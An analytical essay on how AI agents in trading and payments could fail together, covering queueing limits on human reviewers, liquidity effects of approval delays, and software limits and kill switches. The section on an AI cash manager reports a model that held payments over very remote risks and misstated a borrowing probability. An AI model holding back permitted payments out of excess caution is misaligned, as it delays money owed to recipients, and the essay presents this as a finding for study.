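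The combined remedy reduced the severe fall by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions, so the result is fairly robust within the model. But the simulation left out investors who anticipate the agents' selling. They might buy and reduce the fall, or sell first and make it worse.

### Do AI agents herd more than people?

People also tend to trade alike, and so does some of the software they have written. In October 1987, investors were managing $60–90 billion of shares with formulas that sold as prices fell. In August 2007, funds that had used computers to pick similar shares sold them at the same time. AI agents would therefore add to the danger only if they acted more alike than the people and programs they replace.

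One careful comparison suggests instead that language models herd less than people, where herding means ignoring one's own information and following others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see how others had traded. The models based their decisions on their private information 61–97 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51 percent for the professionals. The models set aside their own information because of others' trades in 0–9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals.

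But real agents may not have private hints. If a thousand agents read the same news feed with the same model, they will all sell together even if each relies only on its own information. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that many firms using one model is a separate concern, which they did not study. Their result is good evidence against imitation among agents, but it doesn't address shared faults or shared reactions.

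Other experiments on how AI traders behave have produced conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models relied more on an asset's underlying value than people did, varied less in their strategies, and did not produce the large price bubbles common among human traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), 14 models reproduced well-known patterns of human behaviour, with measurable effects on market stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that behaviour varied widely between models, so a calm market in an earlier experiment may partly reflect how few kinds of agent took part.

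Simulations may also exaggerate herding by giving every agent the same instructions and timing, and Wang and Saxena tested how much this matters. They first showed three models an unsourced report that a company was under investigation for its accounts. The models sold in 77 to 100 percent of cases, and nearly always sold everything they held. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with agents that made the same decisions, and counted a fall of at least 5 percent as a crash.

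With 400 agents, the false report caused a crash in every run. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 percent with 600. Giving the agents five different investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, reduced crashes to 4 percent of runs with 200 agents. With 400, neither this nor mixing the three models prevented any crashes. Differences between agents therefore raised the number needed for a crash but didn't eliminate the risk.

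Models responded very differently to some news. Wang and Saxena replayed the false White House report and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. One model held its shares in 98 percent of decisions, usually because the reports were unconfirmed, while the other two sold in at least 90 percent.

Differences between firms probably do more to prevent simultaneous errors in bill payment than in trading. Two firms with different suppliers and inboxes rarely have to react to the same document at the same moment, whereas a headline reaches all traders at once. But if both firms use the same agent, a bad update could still cause errors at both.

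### Evidence outside simulations

So far, the real cases of correlated failure have come from people and conventional software. On 1 April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that threaten the financial system, but that the risk could rise quickly (Bruce 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In June, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Kohli notes that there is not yet large-scale data on trading by such agents.

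Retail investors may be adopting trading agents faster. By September the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade, according to Wang and Saxena. In a simulated market five times as deep as their original one, 1,500 agents, about 1 percent of the number of Robinhood accounts, were enough to cause a crash in every run. That assumes all 1,500 held the same stock and followed the same model's decisions, which is unlikely for most stocks.

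When failures are rare, an early period without any is weak evidence of safety, so central banks are running simulations of their own. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (2026), in which language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. The BIS plans to compare these models with agents that follow simple rules, which could help show how much of the herding comes from the models and how much from the design of the simulated market.

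## What happens when cases arrive faster than people can check them

When a shared fault makes many agents go wrong together, the approval software may hold a thousand payments for review within minutes. Davidovic and Tourpe write in a footnote that human review is not sufficient on its own, "particularly under time-compressed or clustered failure scenarios", and that firms therefore also need automated safeguards that rely less on people stepping in at the right moment. They don't say how many failures, or how little time, it takes for review to stop working. Treating the reviewers as a queue gives a rough estimate.

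### Reviewers as a queue

Suppose an importer has five reviewers who approve its agents' payments, and each reviewer takes four minutes per case on average. Each can handle 15 cases an hour, so together they can handle 75. If 50 cases arrive per hour, the reviewers are busy two thirds of the time. Some cases still wait, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others.

Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, worked out how often this happens. His Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy:

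P_wait = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)! + B), where B = (a^m/m!) · m/(m − a)

Here m is the number of reviewers and a is the load, which is λ, the number of cases that arrive per hour, divided by μ, the number that one reviewer can handle per hour. The exclamation mark means multiplying all whole numbers up to that one, so 5! is 120. In the example, m is 5 and a is 50/15, or 3.33. B comes to 10.3 and the terms before it add up to 21.2, so a new case has to wait with a probability of 10.3/31.5, or 33 percent. The average wait in hours is

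W = P_wait / (m·μ − λ)

The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives the average wait as the probability that everyone is busy, divided by the spare capacity. The importer has spare capacity of 25 cases an hour, so its average wait is 47 seconds.

| Cases per hour | Chance of having to wait | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
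| 50 | 33% | 47 seconds | 0.5% |
| 60 | 55% | 2 minutes | 4.5% |
| 70 | 84% | 10 minutes | 36% |
| 74 | 97% | 58 minutes | 82% |

The last column is P_wait multiplied by e^(−(m·μ − λ)·w), where w is the waiting time in hours. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) derives this expression for requests to computer servers, but the same mathematics applies to people. At 75 or more cases an hour, the queue keeps growing for as long as cases arrive at that rate. If reviewers are idle for a third of the day and a manager gives them 40 percent more cases, the average wait would be about 13 times as long.

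*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, uses the same formula to judge whether human oversight is fast enough. Oversight fails this test if the average wait is longer than the time the firm has to undo the action before costs mount. In one of its examples, software holds purchase orders of €50,000 or more and refuses them unless someone decides within 10 minutes. Testing only the average is too lenient. At 60 cases an hour, the importer's average wait is only two minutes, but about one case in 22 would still be waiting after 10 minutes.

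Erlang's formula also assumes that cases arrive independently. The importer can use it to work out how many reviewers to employ on ordinary days, but the assumption is false when a shared fault produces many cases at once.

### A thousand payments in ten minutes

The importer buys much of its stock in Denmark. One morning the exchange-rate table that its agents use has a misplaced decimal point, so an $800 invoice appears to be worth $8,000. Within ten minutes, 1,000 payments that would normally go straight to the bank exceed the $5,000 approval threshold and join the queue. For 900 of them, the bank will send the amount in kroner printed on the invoice, so the payment is correct. The other 100 would go out in dollars and be ten times too large.

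If the reviewers take cases in order of arrival and handle 75 an hour, the last of the 1,000 waits about 13.3 hours. The queue takes about 40 hours to return to normal, because the usual 50 cases an hour keep arriving, which leaves spare capacity for only 25 an hour.

Both figures are for five reviewers on duty day and night, which would take 21 employees working 40 hours a week. If the importer employed only five reviewers, working from nine to five, and ordinary cases arrived only during those hours, the last payment in a surge at nine on Monday would wait until Tuesday afternoon for a decision, and the backlog would last until Friday evening.

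The reviewers could hurry instead. To check the surge and the usual 50 cases within an hour, they could spend only about 17 seconds on each. That is long enough to read the agent's summary but not to open the invoice or look up an exchange rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where errors are costly, keeps reviews thorough by capping the review time in each period, but it acknowledges that the cap does not limit the backlog.

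A time limit on each decision wouldn't solve the problem either. If the importer adopted the 600-second rule from *SARC*, its reviewers would decide about 25 of the 1,000 cases in time, and the software would refuse the other 975, including nearly 880 that were correct. *SARC* defends automatic refusal by arguing that automatic approval would make oversight meaningless whenever reviewers are overloaded. Automatic refusal is right for payments that would be hard to recover, but the firm still needs a way to pay its suppliers.

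If the agents resubmit refused payments, the surge returns. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI output, includes work that returns to the queue because an earlier attempt left an error. On an ordinary day, the importer's reviewers receive 50 new cases an hour. If a third of the cases they finished came back, they would receive 75 an hour in total, and the queue would grow without limit. Agents should therefore not resubmit a refused payment unless something about it has changed.

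### Which payments are still worth the wait

The break-even formula, x* = c / (p·(1 − r)·d − h·T), includes the cost of delay, so the importer can use it to see which payments are worth holding during the surge. The wait T rises from five minutes to 13.3 hours. The other estimates stay the same, including the cost of an hour's delay, which is 0.01 percent of the amount.

| | Payments that used the bad rate | Ordinary payments in the same queue |
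| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being wrong (p) | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average saving from a review | 4.8% of the amount | 0.096% of the amount |
| Cost of waiting 13.3 hours | 0.133% of the amount | 0.133% of the amount |
| Break-even amount | $107 | None |

For payments that used the bad rate, the threshold drops from $5,250 to about $107, so the importer should hold more of these payments than it does. A Danish invoice worth $300 appears as $3,000, which is still below the $5,000 threshold, so the payment goes out unchecked.

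For ordinary payments, the delay alone now costs more than a review saves, whatever the amount. Holding a $20,000 payment saves $19.20 on average but costs about $32. *Queue & AI* reaches the compatible conclusion that checking AI output more carefully is not necessarily rational when reviewers' attention is scarce. But the result for ordinary payments depends on the estimated cost of delay. If an hour's wait cost a tenth as much, the threshold for reviewing them would be about $6,000, hardly higher than on a normal day.

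The importer can avoid the problem by separating the suspect payments from the ordinary cases. Four reviewers can handle the ordinary 50 cases an hour with an average wait of about four minutes, so the usual threshold makes sense again. The fifth can work on the suspect payments, which stay on hold. In a single queue, a correct payment to a shipping company would wait half a day behind a thousand Danish invoices.

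Software can sort the payments only by a feature it can recognize before anyone reviews them, such as the agent, its model version or the data it used. When a fault is new, nobody knows which feature to sort by, so the importer could start by giving a separate queue to any group of agents whose held payments suddenly rise to several times their usual number.

Another reason to keep cases out of a crowded queue is that each review delays the cases behind it. The break-even formula counts only the delay to the payment under review. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models AI tasks that go to human experts, accounts for the other delays by adding a congestion cost that rises with the length of the queue. In the importer's single queue, one more case at the front would delay about 3,000 others by 48 seconds each before the backlog cleared, or 40 hours in total. If the average payment were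 $10,000, that delay would cost $40, eight times the cost of the review.

### Finding the fault from a few cases

A cluster of errors overwhelms people who check payments one by one, but it also makes the fault easier to find. If 10 percent of the held payments are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors they see have a 71 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.94²⁰). Five people can check 20 cases in 16 minutes. If they check 50, which takes 40 minutes, their chance of finding an error rises to 95 percent.

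On an ordinary day, when one payment in 500 is wrong, the same reviewers would find an error in a sample of 20 only about 2 percent of the time. Finding one is therefore strong evidence that something has changed, especially when the queue has just grown by a thousand cases. The reviewers should then look for the cause, starting with what the wrong payment has in common with the rest.

At that point, holding the whole group is better than deciding each case. Checking all 1,000 payments would cost $5,000 and stop 60 of the 100 errors. Each of the remaining 40 would overpay a supplier by $7,200, and the importer would lose about $230,000 after recovering a fifth of the money. If an employee needs three hours to find and correct the exchange rate, holding all 1,000 payments for that long costs at most $2,400, even counting each at its inflated amount. The software can then recalculate the amounts,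 including those the reviewers would have missed.

The 71 percent figure is correct only if reviewers catch or miss each error independently. They don't if they share a misunderstanding, as Citibank's three approvers did. Suppose reviewers recognize 60 percent of the kinds of fault that occur and always miss the rest. A sample of 20 then has only a 53 percent chance of exposing the fault, and a larger sample cannot raise that chance above 60 percent.

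The footnote by Davidovic and Tourpe is therefore right about reviewers who must decide every case separately, but clustering and a shortage of time have different effects. Clustered errors leave a common trace, so a few people can find the cause while the payments are on hold. Instant payments below the threshold become final before anyone has drawn a sample, so people can at best prevent the next ones. A single wrong payment that settles in seconds is even harder to catch because it isn't part of a cluster.

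### Real backlogs

Published figures on how well people approve payments during a surge are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from teams that investigate alerts about possible money laundering. These alerts concern transactions that have already gone through, and the cases below involved conventional monitoring software rather than AI agents.

The best-documented backlog is that of the crypto exchange Coinbase. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2023), Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their level in January 2020. By the end of 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. Coinbase hired over 1,000 outside contractors to work through them, and in April 2022 it told the regulator that the backlog was gone.

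Coinbase's own quality checks had found serious problems by then. The company had an audit firm examine the work of three contractors, which together had cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the alerts in the firm's sample failed the check. For one contractor, 96 percent of 186 alerts of one kind failed, and Coinbase decided to review again all of the roughly 11,000 alerts that contractor had cleared. For another, 73 percent of one kind of alert failed, and Coinbase reopened about 41,000 of that contractor's cases.

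These percentages probably overstate how badly people perform under pressure. Coinbase picked the three contractors because their work looked poor, and there is no comparable figure from quieter times. A failed check also doesn't necessarily mean that the contractor overlooked a crime. Pressure may not have been the main cause, since NYDFS also blames weak supervision and training that could not cope with so many newcomers. But a firm that hires in a hurry will often have both problems. Coinbase's count of remaining alerts suggested success for several months, and only a sample of finished work showed how poor the reviews were.

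The payments company Block had a similar problem with its Cash App. According to BankersOnline's report on the regulator's order (NYDFS, 2025), Block's backlog of alerts grew from 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020, partly because it failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate. A firm has far more time to hire and train people when a backlog grows over two years than when a fault spreads in ten minutes.

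From 2004, U.S. Bank set part of its monitoring system to generate a fixed number of alerts per month, whatever the level of risk, according to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). Its parent company accepted in a settlement with the Department of Justice that the bank had based such limits on staffing levels and resources. When the bank tested transactions below the cut-off for alerts, it concluded that it was missing a large number of suspicious ones. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, found that the bank had willfully broken the law, and later added that the bank had too few staff to review even the reduced number of alerts.

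*SARC* is right that a firm must consider how many reviewers it has when it chooses a threshold. But U.S. Bank limited its alerts to what its staff could handle without considering the risk. An importer that raised its threshold to $10,000 during the surge would empty the review queue at once, because the Danish payments each appear to be worth $8,000, but it would also release all 100 wrong ones.

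### Ways to work through a backlog

A firm with a thousand cases in the queue has to decide which to check first, and whether to check them all.

| Response | Result in the example | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | The last payment waits 13.3 hours | Urgent payments wait behind trivial ones |
| Largest first | If 200 payments contain 80% of the money, reviewers check that share in under three hours | Small payments may wait for days |
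| Random sample of 20 | Reviewers find an error in 16 minutes, with 71% probability | The sample looks clean by luck |
| Bulk approval | Nobody waits | All 100 wrong payments go out |
| Five more reviewers | The last payment waits 6.7 hours and the backlog clears in 10 | New reviewers miss more errors |

Reviewing cases in the order they arrive is easy to explain and stops employees from favouring a supplier they like. It suits an ordinary day, when the queue is short and the order hardly matters. In a surge, reviewers may spend hours on harmless cases because those arrived first.

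Reviewing the largest payments first protects more money per hour, but ranking by size works poorly if some payments are more likely to be wrong than others. Reviewing a $2,000 payment with a 10 percent chance of being wrong saves $96 on average, five times as much as reviewing a $20,000 payment with a 0.2 percent chance. The firm should rank cases by how much a review is likely to save and move payments with an imminent deadline forward. Ranking by size also fails when the fault makes amounts too small, because the wrong payments then go to the back of the queue.

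Sampling works best against a fault that affects many payments. If only 1 percent of the 1,000 payments were wrong, reviewers checking a random sample of 20 would miss all ten wrong payments about 82 percent of the time. A clean sample is therefore a weak reason to approve the rest, especially if an attacker may have caused the surge to hide one fraudulent payment.

Bulk approval makes sense once the firm has found the cause and corrected the payments. Before that, it amounts to no approval, although the records will list a person's approval for every payment. People will feel strong pressure to use it after a few hours, when suppliers are calling and most of the cases they have opened were fine.

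Doubling the number of reviewers can cut the time needed to clear a backlog by more than half. Five more reviewers would double the importer's capacity to 150 cases an hour but quadruple its spare capacity, from 25 to 100, so the backlog would clear in 10 hours instead of 40. The extra reviewers need to know the work already, for example because they work in accounts and review payments one day a month. If the importer started recruiting when the surge began, the new reviewers would arrive long after the queue had cleared, and Coinbase's experience suggests that their approvals would need checking too.

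*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how many cases a reviewer can handle at each level of risk. If more cases arrive than reviewers can handle, the system must slow the agents' work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends tracking how long cases have been waiting and how long people spend on each one. If the importer's reviewers went from spending four minutes on a case to 20 seconds, this would be a sign to a manager that they had stopped checking, even if the number of cases per hour looked excellent.

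For the importer, a sensible limit might be 75 waiting cases, which is an hour's work for the whole team. The surge adds 100 cases a minute, so the queue would reach the limit in about 45 seconds. If the software then paused the agents sending the extra cases, more than 900 of the 1,000 payments would never enter the queue. The Danish suppliers wouldn't get their money any sooner, but the reviewers could look for the fault in a sample while other payments went out on time.

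## How waiting for approval can cause or ease a cash shortage

While the importer's reviewers look for the bad exchange rate, 900 correct payments wait in the queue and the suppliers go unpaid. Some suppliers may have planned to spend the money that day on wages or bills. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that delays from human approval could increase liquidity risk. But the delay also keeps cash in the account of a payer who is about to send it to the wrong place.

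### How one sum of money settles several debts

Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million, B owes C $100 million, and C owes A $100 million. Only A has cash. A pays B, B uses the money to pay C, and C uses it to pay A. The same $100 million has settled $300 million of debt. Bankers call this recycling. Banks get much of their intraday liquidity, the money they can use during the day to make payments as they fall due, from other banks' payments.

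Now suppose B's payment has to wait for a person's approval. B is holding $100 million it doesn't need, while C has no cash to pay A. C can borrow $100 million, pay A, and repay the loan once B's money arrives. The banks then need $200 million of cash instead of $100 million. If C can't borrow, its payment to A will also be late, even though B owes C as much as C owes A. In a ring of ten such banks, one held payment would require one extra loan or block eight other payments.

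At 5 percent annual interest, borrowing $100 million for three hours costs C only about $1,700. The shortage becomes serious if nobody will lend to C, or if many banks need to borrow at once.

Real banks reuse money far more than those in the example. *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001* (McAndrews and Potter, 2002) examines Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, which settles each payment individually and immediately. In August 2001, banks sent more than $1.6 trillion a day over Fedwire while holding only about $15 billion in their accounts at the Federal Reserve, so each dollar changed hands more than 100 times a day on average.

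AI agents that pay from their own crypto wallets recycle much less money, because each wallet needs its own reserve. *AgentBank* (2026) proposes a blockchain bank where agents would pool their money, and estimates that this would reduce idle cash by 52 to 77 percent compared with separate wallets. But a smaller reserve leaves less to fall back on when an expected payment is late.

### How a delay could spread

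Approval can cause a wider shortage only if receivers depend on incoming money and approval delays that money until after they need it. A wider shortage also requires that, in times of stress, more payments go to review and the wait grows, and that receivers then hold back their own payments.

The evidence that banks depend on incoming payments is good. McAndrews and Potter described a bank's behaviour with the equation

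P = a + b·R

where P is what the bank pays out, R what it has recently received, a what it would pay anyway, and b the share of each extra dollar received that it passes on. For 20 large banks on ordinary days, they estimated b at 0.765. If every bank behaved this way, a missing $1 million would reduce the receiver's payments by $765,000, the next bank's by $585,000, and so on. Together with the original payment, the reduction would come to 1/(1 − 0.765), or about $4.3 million. Most of these payments would still go out later, so the figure measures how far a delay spreads and not how much money anyone loses.

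Approval doesn't always make a payment late. In 2001, banks typically sent most of their Fedwire payments between 3:30 and 5:30 p.m. If an agent submits a payment at 9 a.m. and the bank plans to send it at 4 p.m., a reviewer can take six hours without delaying the payment. There is no such slack for an instant payment, or for one from an agent that manages cash so tightly that it prepares each payment only when the money for it arrives. Davidovic and Tourpe seem to have this in mind when they link the danger to optimizing payment flows as a whole.

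Financial stress may lengthen the wait. Customers worried about a bank or a market make larger payments than usual and send money to new accounts, both of which often trigger review. Waiting times can also rise much faster than the number of cases, as they did for the importer's reviewers. But there are no published measurements of approval queues for payments during a financial crisis.

The receivers' reaction matters most. C can't tell whether B's payment is waiting for an employee's approval or B is about to fail, so C may keep its remaining cash and stop paying others. B could easily reduce this risk by telling C that the payment is under review and when to expect a decision.

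### When a price moves during the wait

Davidovic and Tourpe also warn that approval delays could make hedging less effective. A hedge is a trade that reduces an existing risk. Suppose the importer will owe 70 million Danish kroner in three months, worth $10 million today. Its agent proposes fixing the exchange rate now, but the trade has to wait for approval. If the krone rises in the meantime, the importer pays more.

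The typical price movement during the wait is roughly

amount × volatility × √(T/N)

where volatility is the typical movement over a year, T the wait in hours and N the number of trading hours in a year. With a volatility of 10 percent and 6,240 trading hours, a two-hour wait exposes the importer to a typical gain or loss of about $18,000. If volatility triples in a crisis, this rises to about $54,000.

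If the krone is as likely to fall as to rise, the delay costs the importer nothing on average and only prolongs its exposure to the risk it wanted to remove. In normal conditions, that risk is about $500,000 over the full three months, and a hedge that starts two hours late still removes nearly all of it.

Delay is a much bigger problem for a bank that has sold options and must adjust its hedge each time the price moves. By the time someone approves a trade, the bank may need one of a different size. The bank would do better to approve the hedging rule and its limits in advance than to approve each trade.

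### The source of the warning

Davidovic and Tourpe make the warning about liquidity and hedging in a single sentence, citing the Bank of England's February 2026 summary of its roundtables with banks and insurers. The summary records participants' doubts about keeping a human in the loop, but it contains nothing about payment delays, liquidity or hedging, so it doesn't support the warning.

The Artificial Intelligence Consortium's minutes from the same month, also published by the Bank of England, are no better as a source. The closest remark is some members' worry that a kill switch might impede payments across the financial system, which concerns the effect of shutting a system down rather than of waiting for someone to approve a payment.

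A participant may have made the point at a roundtable and the summary left it out, or Davidovic and Tourpe may have meant to cite another document. The warning is plausible but still lacks a source. The best evidence comes from times when other causes delayed payments between banks, and none of it involves AI agents.

### Two failures that delayed payments

In November 1985, a software fault at the Bank of New York, which handled government securities trades for dealers, left the bank unable to deliver securities to buyers and collect payment. Securities kept arriving, and each arrival automatically took money out of the bank's account at the Federal Reserve. The bank had to borrow about $22.6 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and paid about $5 million in interest.

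The Bank of New York was short of cash because money kept going out while the fault blocked money coming in. A firm could cause the same problem on a smaller scale by requiring approval for its agent's sales but not its purchases. Purchases would settle automatically while sales waited for a reviewer, so the firm could run out of cash even with plenty of assets to sell.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged telephone connections and forced large banks to evacuate payment offices in Lower Manhattan. Some banks could receive money but not send it, so it piled up in their accounts while other banks ran short. That day, the value of Fedwire payments fell to about three quarters of normal, and banks sent more than a third of that value after the usual closing time of 6:30 p.m.

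| Date in 2001 | Payments sent over Fedwire | Banks' opening balances at the Federal Reserve | Share of an extra dollar received that banks passed on (b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 September | $1,591 billion | $13 billion | 0.77 (average of ordinary days) |
| 11 September | $1,216 billion | $13 billion | 0.23 |
| 12 September | $1,696 billion | $44 billion | 0.36 |
| 13 September | $1,952 billion | $104 billion | 0.20 |
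| 14 September | $2,009 billion | $121 billion | 0.60 |
| 17 September | $2,312 billion | $111 billion | 1.19 |

The value of payments recovered within a day, but on 13 September banks still passed on only about 20 cents of each extra dollar they received. They could make their payments because the Federal Reserve supplied the cash they normally got from one another. Its emergency loans to banks rose from about $200 million to about $45 billion on 12 September. It also waived overdraft fees and contacted banks to encourage them to keep paying.

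McAndrews and Potter offer two explanations for the fall in b. Banks may have held on to cash because they no longer knew when money would arrive. Or the damaged connections may have slowed the work needed to release a payment, including checks between credit officers and payment staff that approvals were in place. The second explanation involves human approval, but McAndrews and Potter did not measure how much delay approval caused. Payments were still disorderly on Friday, 14 September, when most communications worked again, which suggests that caution was at least part of the reason.

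A receiver lacks the same cash whether an approval queue or a terrorist attack delayed the payment, so the comparison is useful even though a queue is a much smaller disturbance. *Payment system disruptions and the federal reserve following September 11, 2001* reviewed several banking crises and concluded that operational failures and credit problems have similar effects on payment systems.

### How many cautious banks it takes

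Afonso and Shin (2008), in *Precautionary Demand and Liquidity in Payment Systems*, simulated what happens when banks start to hold back payments. They based their 50 simulated banks on the largest users of Fedwire, which accounted for 87 percent of the value sent over it in 2008. The Federal Reserve let most of these users overdraw their accounts during the day, up to a limit.

In normal conditions, each simulated bank paid out at most 80 percent of the money it had received, plus up to half its overdraft limit. Once it had used half that limit, it became cautious and paid out at most 20 percent of what it received, plus up to 0.5 percent of the limit. Any other payments had to wait. Afonso and Shin based the 20 percent on the estimates from September 2001.

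In one experiment, a rumour led all other banks to stop paying one large bank, which kept paying them to show that it was sound. The large bank had used half its overdraft limit by about 11 a.m. and reached the limit shortly after 1 p.m. It ended the day with a large overdraft and many unsent payments.

In another experiment, six banks were cautious from the start. Cash piled up in their accounts, other banks used up their overdrafts to cover the shortfall, and some of them became cautious too. Eventually so many banks held back that the system froze. Some payments also failed to settle by closing time when cautious banks paid out up to 30, 40 or 60 percent of what they received. The effect was weaker when only one bank was cautious at first.

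A stuck approval queue at one bank should therefore do limited damage. The six-bank experiment is closer to a shared fault that sends payments from several large banks to review at the same time. Even then, the delay turns into a freeze only if the receiving banks become cautious. Afonso and Shin note that CHAPS, Britain's large-value payment system, had proved resilient to operational disruptions in simulations where banks were assumed not to change how they respond to incoming payments.

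Each of Afonso and Shin's experiments shows a single simulated day instead of an average over many, and leaves out emergency action by the central bank. American banks have also held far more money at the Federal Reserve since 2008, but Afonso, Duffie and colleagues (2022) found in *Interbank Payment Timing is Still Closely Coupled* that the banks still relied heavily on incoming payments.

The sums also have to be large. If each of the importer's 900 correct invoices is for $800, its queue is holding up $720,000, which no large bank would notice. A small supplier might notice that its share is late, and it can't borrow from the central bank as a bank can.

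### An AI model as cash manager

Cash managers at banks delay some payments to keep money for more urgent ones. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements and Desai of the Bank of Canada tested whether an AI model could make such decisions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model three simple scenarios and ran each one ten times.

| Scenario | The model's usual answer | Runs with this answer |
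| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment next | Hold both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1 and hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| Choose how much cash to set aside, at a cost, before several likely payments in and out | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

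The model was very cautious in the first scenario. It still held both payments in all ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5 percent, and in seven of ten when the chance was 0.1 percent. Whether this was prudent depends on the cost of delay, which the prompt didn't give.

Aldasoro and Desai say that the usual answer in the second scenario was not fully optimal. Sending $1 carried the same risk as sending $2 but settled less. If the expected $2 arrived, the bank could send the $2 payment and still have $10 for the urgent one. If it didn't arrive, sending even $1 would leave the bank short.

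In the third scenario, the model's answer of setting aside $5 was reasonable, but it miscalculated the chance of having to borrow as 0.045 percent. The bank had a 99 percent chance of receiving $5 in each of two periods and a 90 percent chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment. With $5 set aside, it would have to borrow if the urgent payment came up and either receipt failed to arrive. The chance of that is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8 percent, 40 times the model's figure. A person who approved the decision after reading only the $5 amount would not have noticed the error.

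Aldasoro and Desai also had a ChatGPT agent fill in a questionnaire about cash management by itself. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to refer such cases to a person. This is sensible, but if the transfers are genuine, the referral makes the receiver wait for an unusually large sum.

These were simplified exercises with one agent that considered only its own bank's costs. If many banks used an agent that holds back small payments because of a remote risk, they might behave like the cautious banks in Afonso and Shin's simulation, even if no payments were waiting for human approval. Aldasoro and Desai want people to stay involved, particularly in high-stakes decisions and in situations unlike the model's training data. In a later policy brief, they suggest starting with low-risk work, such as queues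 of non-urgent payments, and simulating many agents together before any system-wide use.

### When a delay protects cash

Holding a payment keeps cash with the payer, which helps when the payment is wrong. Without the hold, the importer's 100 wrong payments would overpay suppliers by $7,200 each, or $720,000 in total. Even after recovering a fifth of that, the importer would lose $576,000 and might struggle to pay its own bills. The hold also delays 900 correct payments, which happen to total $720,000 as well. Suppliers receive that money up to 13.3 hours late, which costs at most about $960 at the earlier estimate of 0.01 percent an hour.

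| Payment on hold | Who gains from the delay | Who loses from the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong payment | The payer | An honest recipient loses nothing it was owed |
| A correct payment | The payer, who keeps the cash for longer | The recipient, and perhaps those it has to pay |
| A hedge | Nobody reliably | The firm, which stays exposed to the risk |
| A withdrawal during a bank run | The bank and the depositors who stay | The depositor who needs the money |

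A payer that gains from paying late may have little reason to speed up its reviews. A firm short of cash could even delay approving correct payments because it can't afford to make them yet.

Bank runs are the strongest argument for slowing down payments even when they are correct. On 9 March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits. According to California's banking regulator, the bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million. It expected requests for another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it that morning. By comparison, depositors withdrew about $17 billion over ten days in 2008 from Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail.

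If the $42 billion had left at an even rate over ten hours, the $958 million shortfall would have equaled less than 14 minutes of withdrawals. Holding each withdrawal for an extra 15 minutes would have left the bank with a little cash that evening, but not enough to meet the next day's requests. A delay would therefore have helped only if the bank had used the time to raise money. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank had not tested borrowing from the Fed and couldn't move its securities quickly enough to use them as collateral. Several more hours might have made a difference, but would not have undone the bank's large losses on its bonds.

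Finance managers and other people, not AI agents, decided to withdraw the money in this run, so requiring a person's approval would not by itself have prevented it. Each of them had good reason to withdraw, because most of the deposits exceeded the insurance limit. On 12 March, the government guaranteed all deposits, so depositors who had left their money in the bank lost none of it. But nobody could have counted on that three days earlier, and a company that had to pay wages on Friday couldn't wait to find out.

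A delay can also make depositors withdraw their money sooner. Until the SEC abolished the practice in 2023, some American money market funds could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days if their easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds approaching this threshold because they feared being locked in. A waiting period that always applies gives people less reason to hurry than one that begins when a bank is in trouble. Requiring approval for payments with unusual amounts or high risk scores resembles the second kind, because it holds more payments just when depositors are most nervous.

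## Limits and stops that act without waiting for a person

Human approval fails when reviewers are asleep, overloaded or slower than the payments, and a long wait can leave the payee short of cash. Software can enforce limits at any hour and within milliseconds. People have to choose those limits in advance, but they don't need to be present when an agent reaches one.

### What each control can limit

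| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefunded balance or hard limit | The amount an agent can lose | Wrong payments below the limit |
| Speed limit | Payments sent, or cases sent to reviewers, per hour | A single large mistake |
| Mandate | What the agent may buy, from whom and until when | Mistakes within the mandate |
| Circuit breaker | How long a fault runs before a pause | Losses before the pause, and after it if the fault remains |
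| Kill switch | All further action by the agent | Final payments, and investments the agent has already bought |

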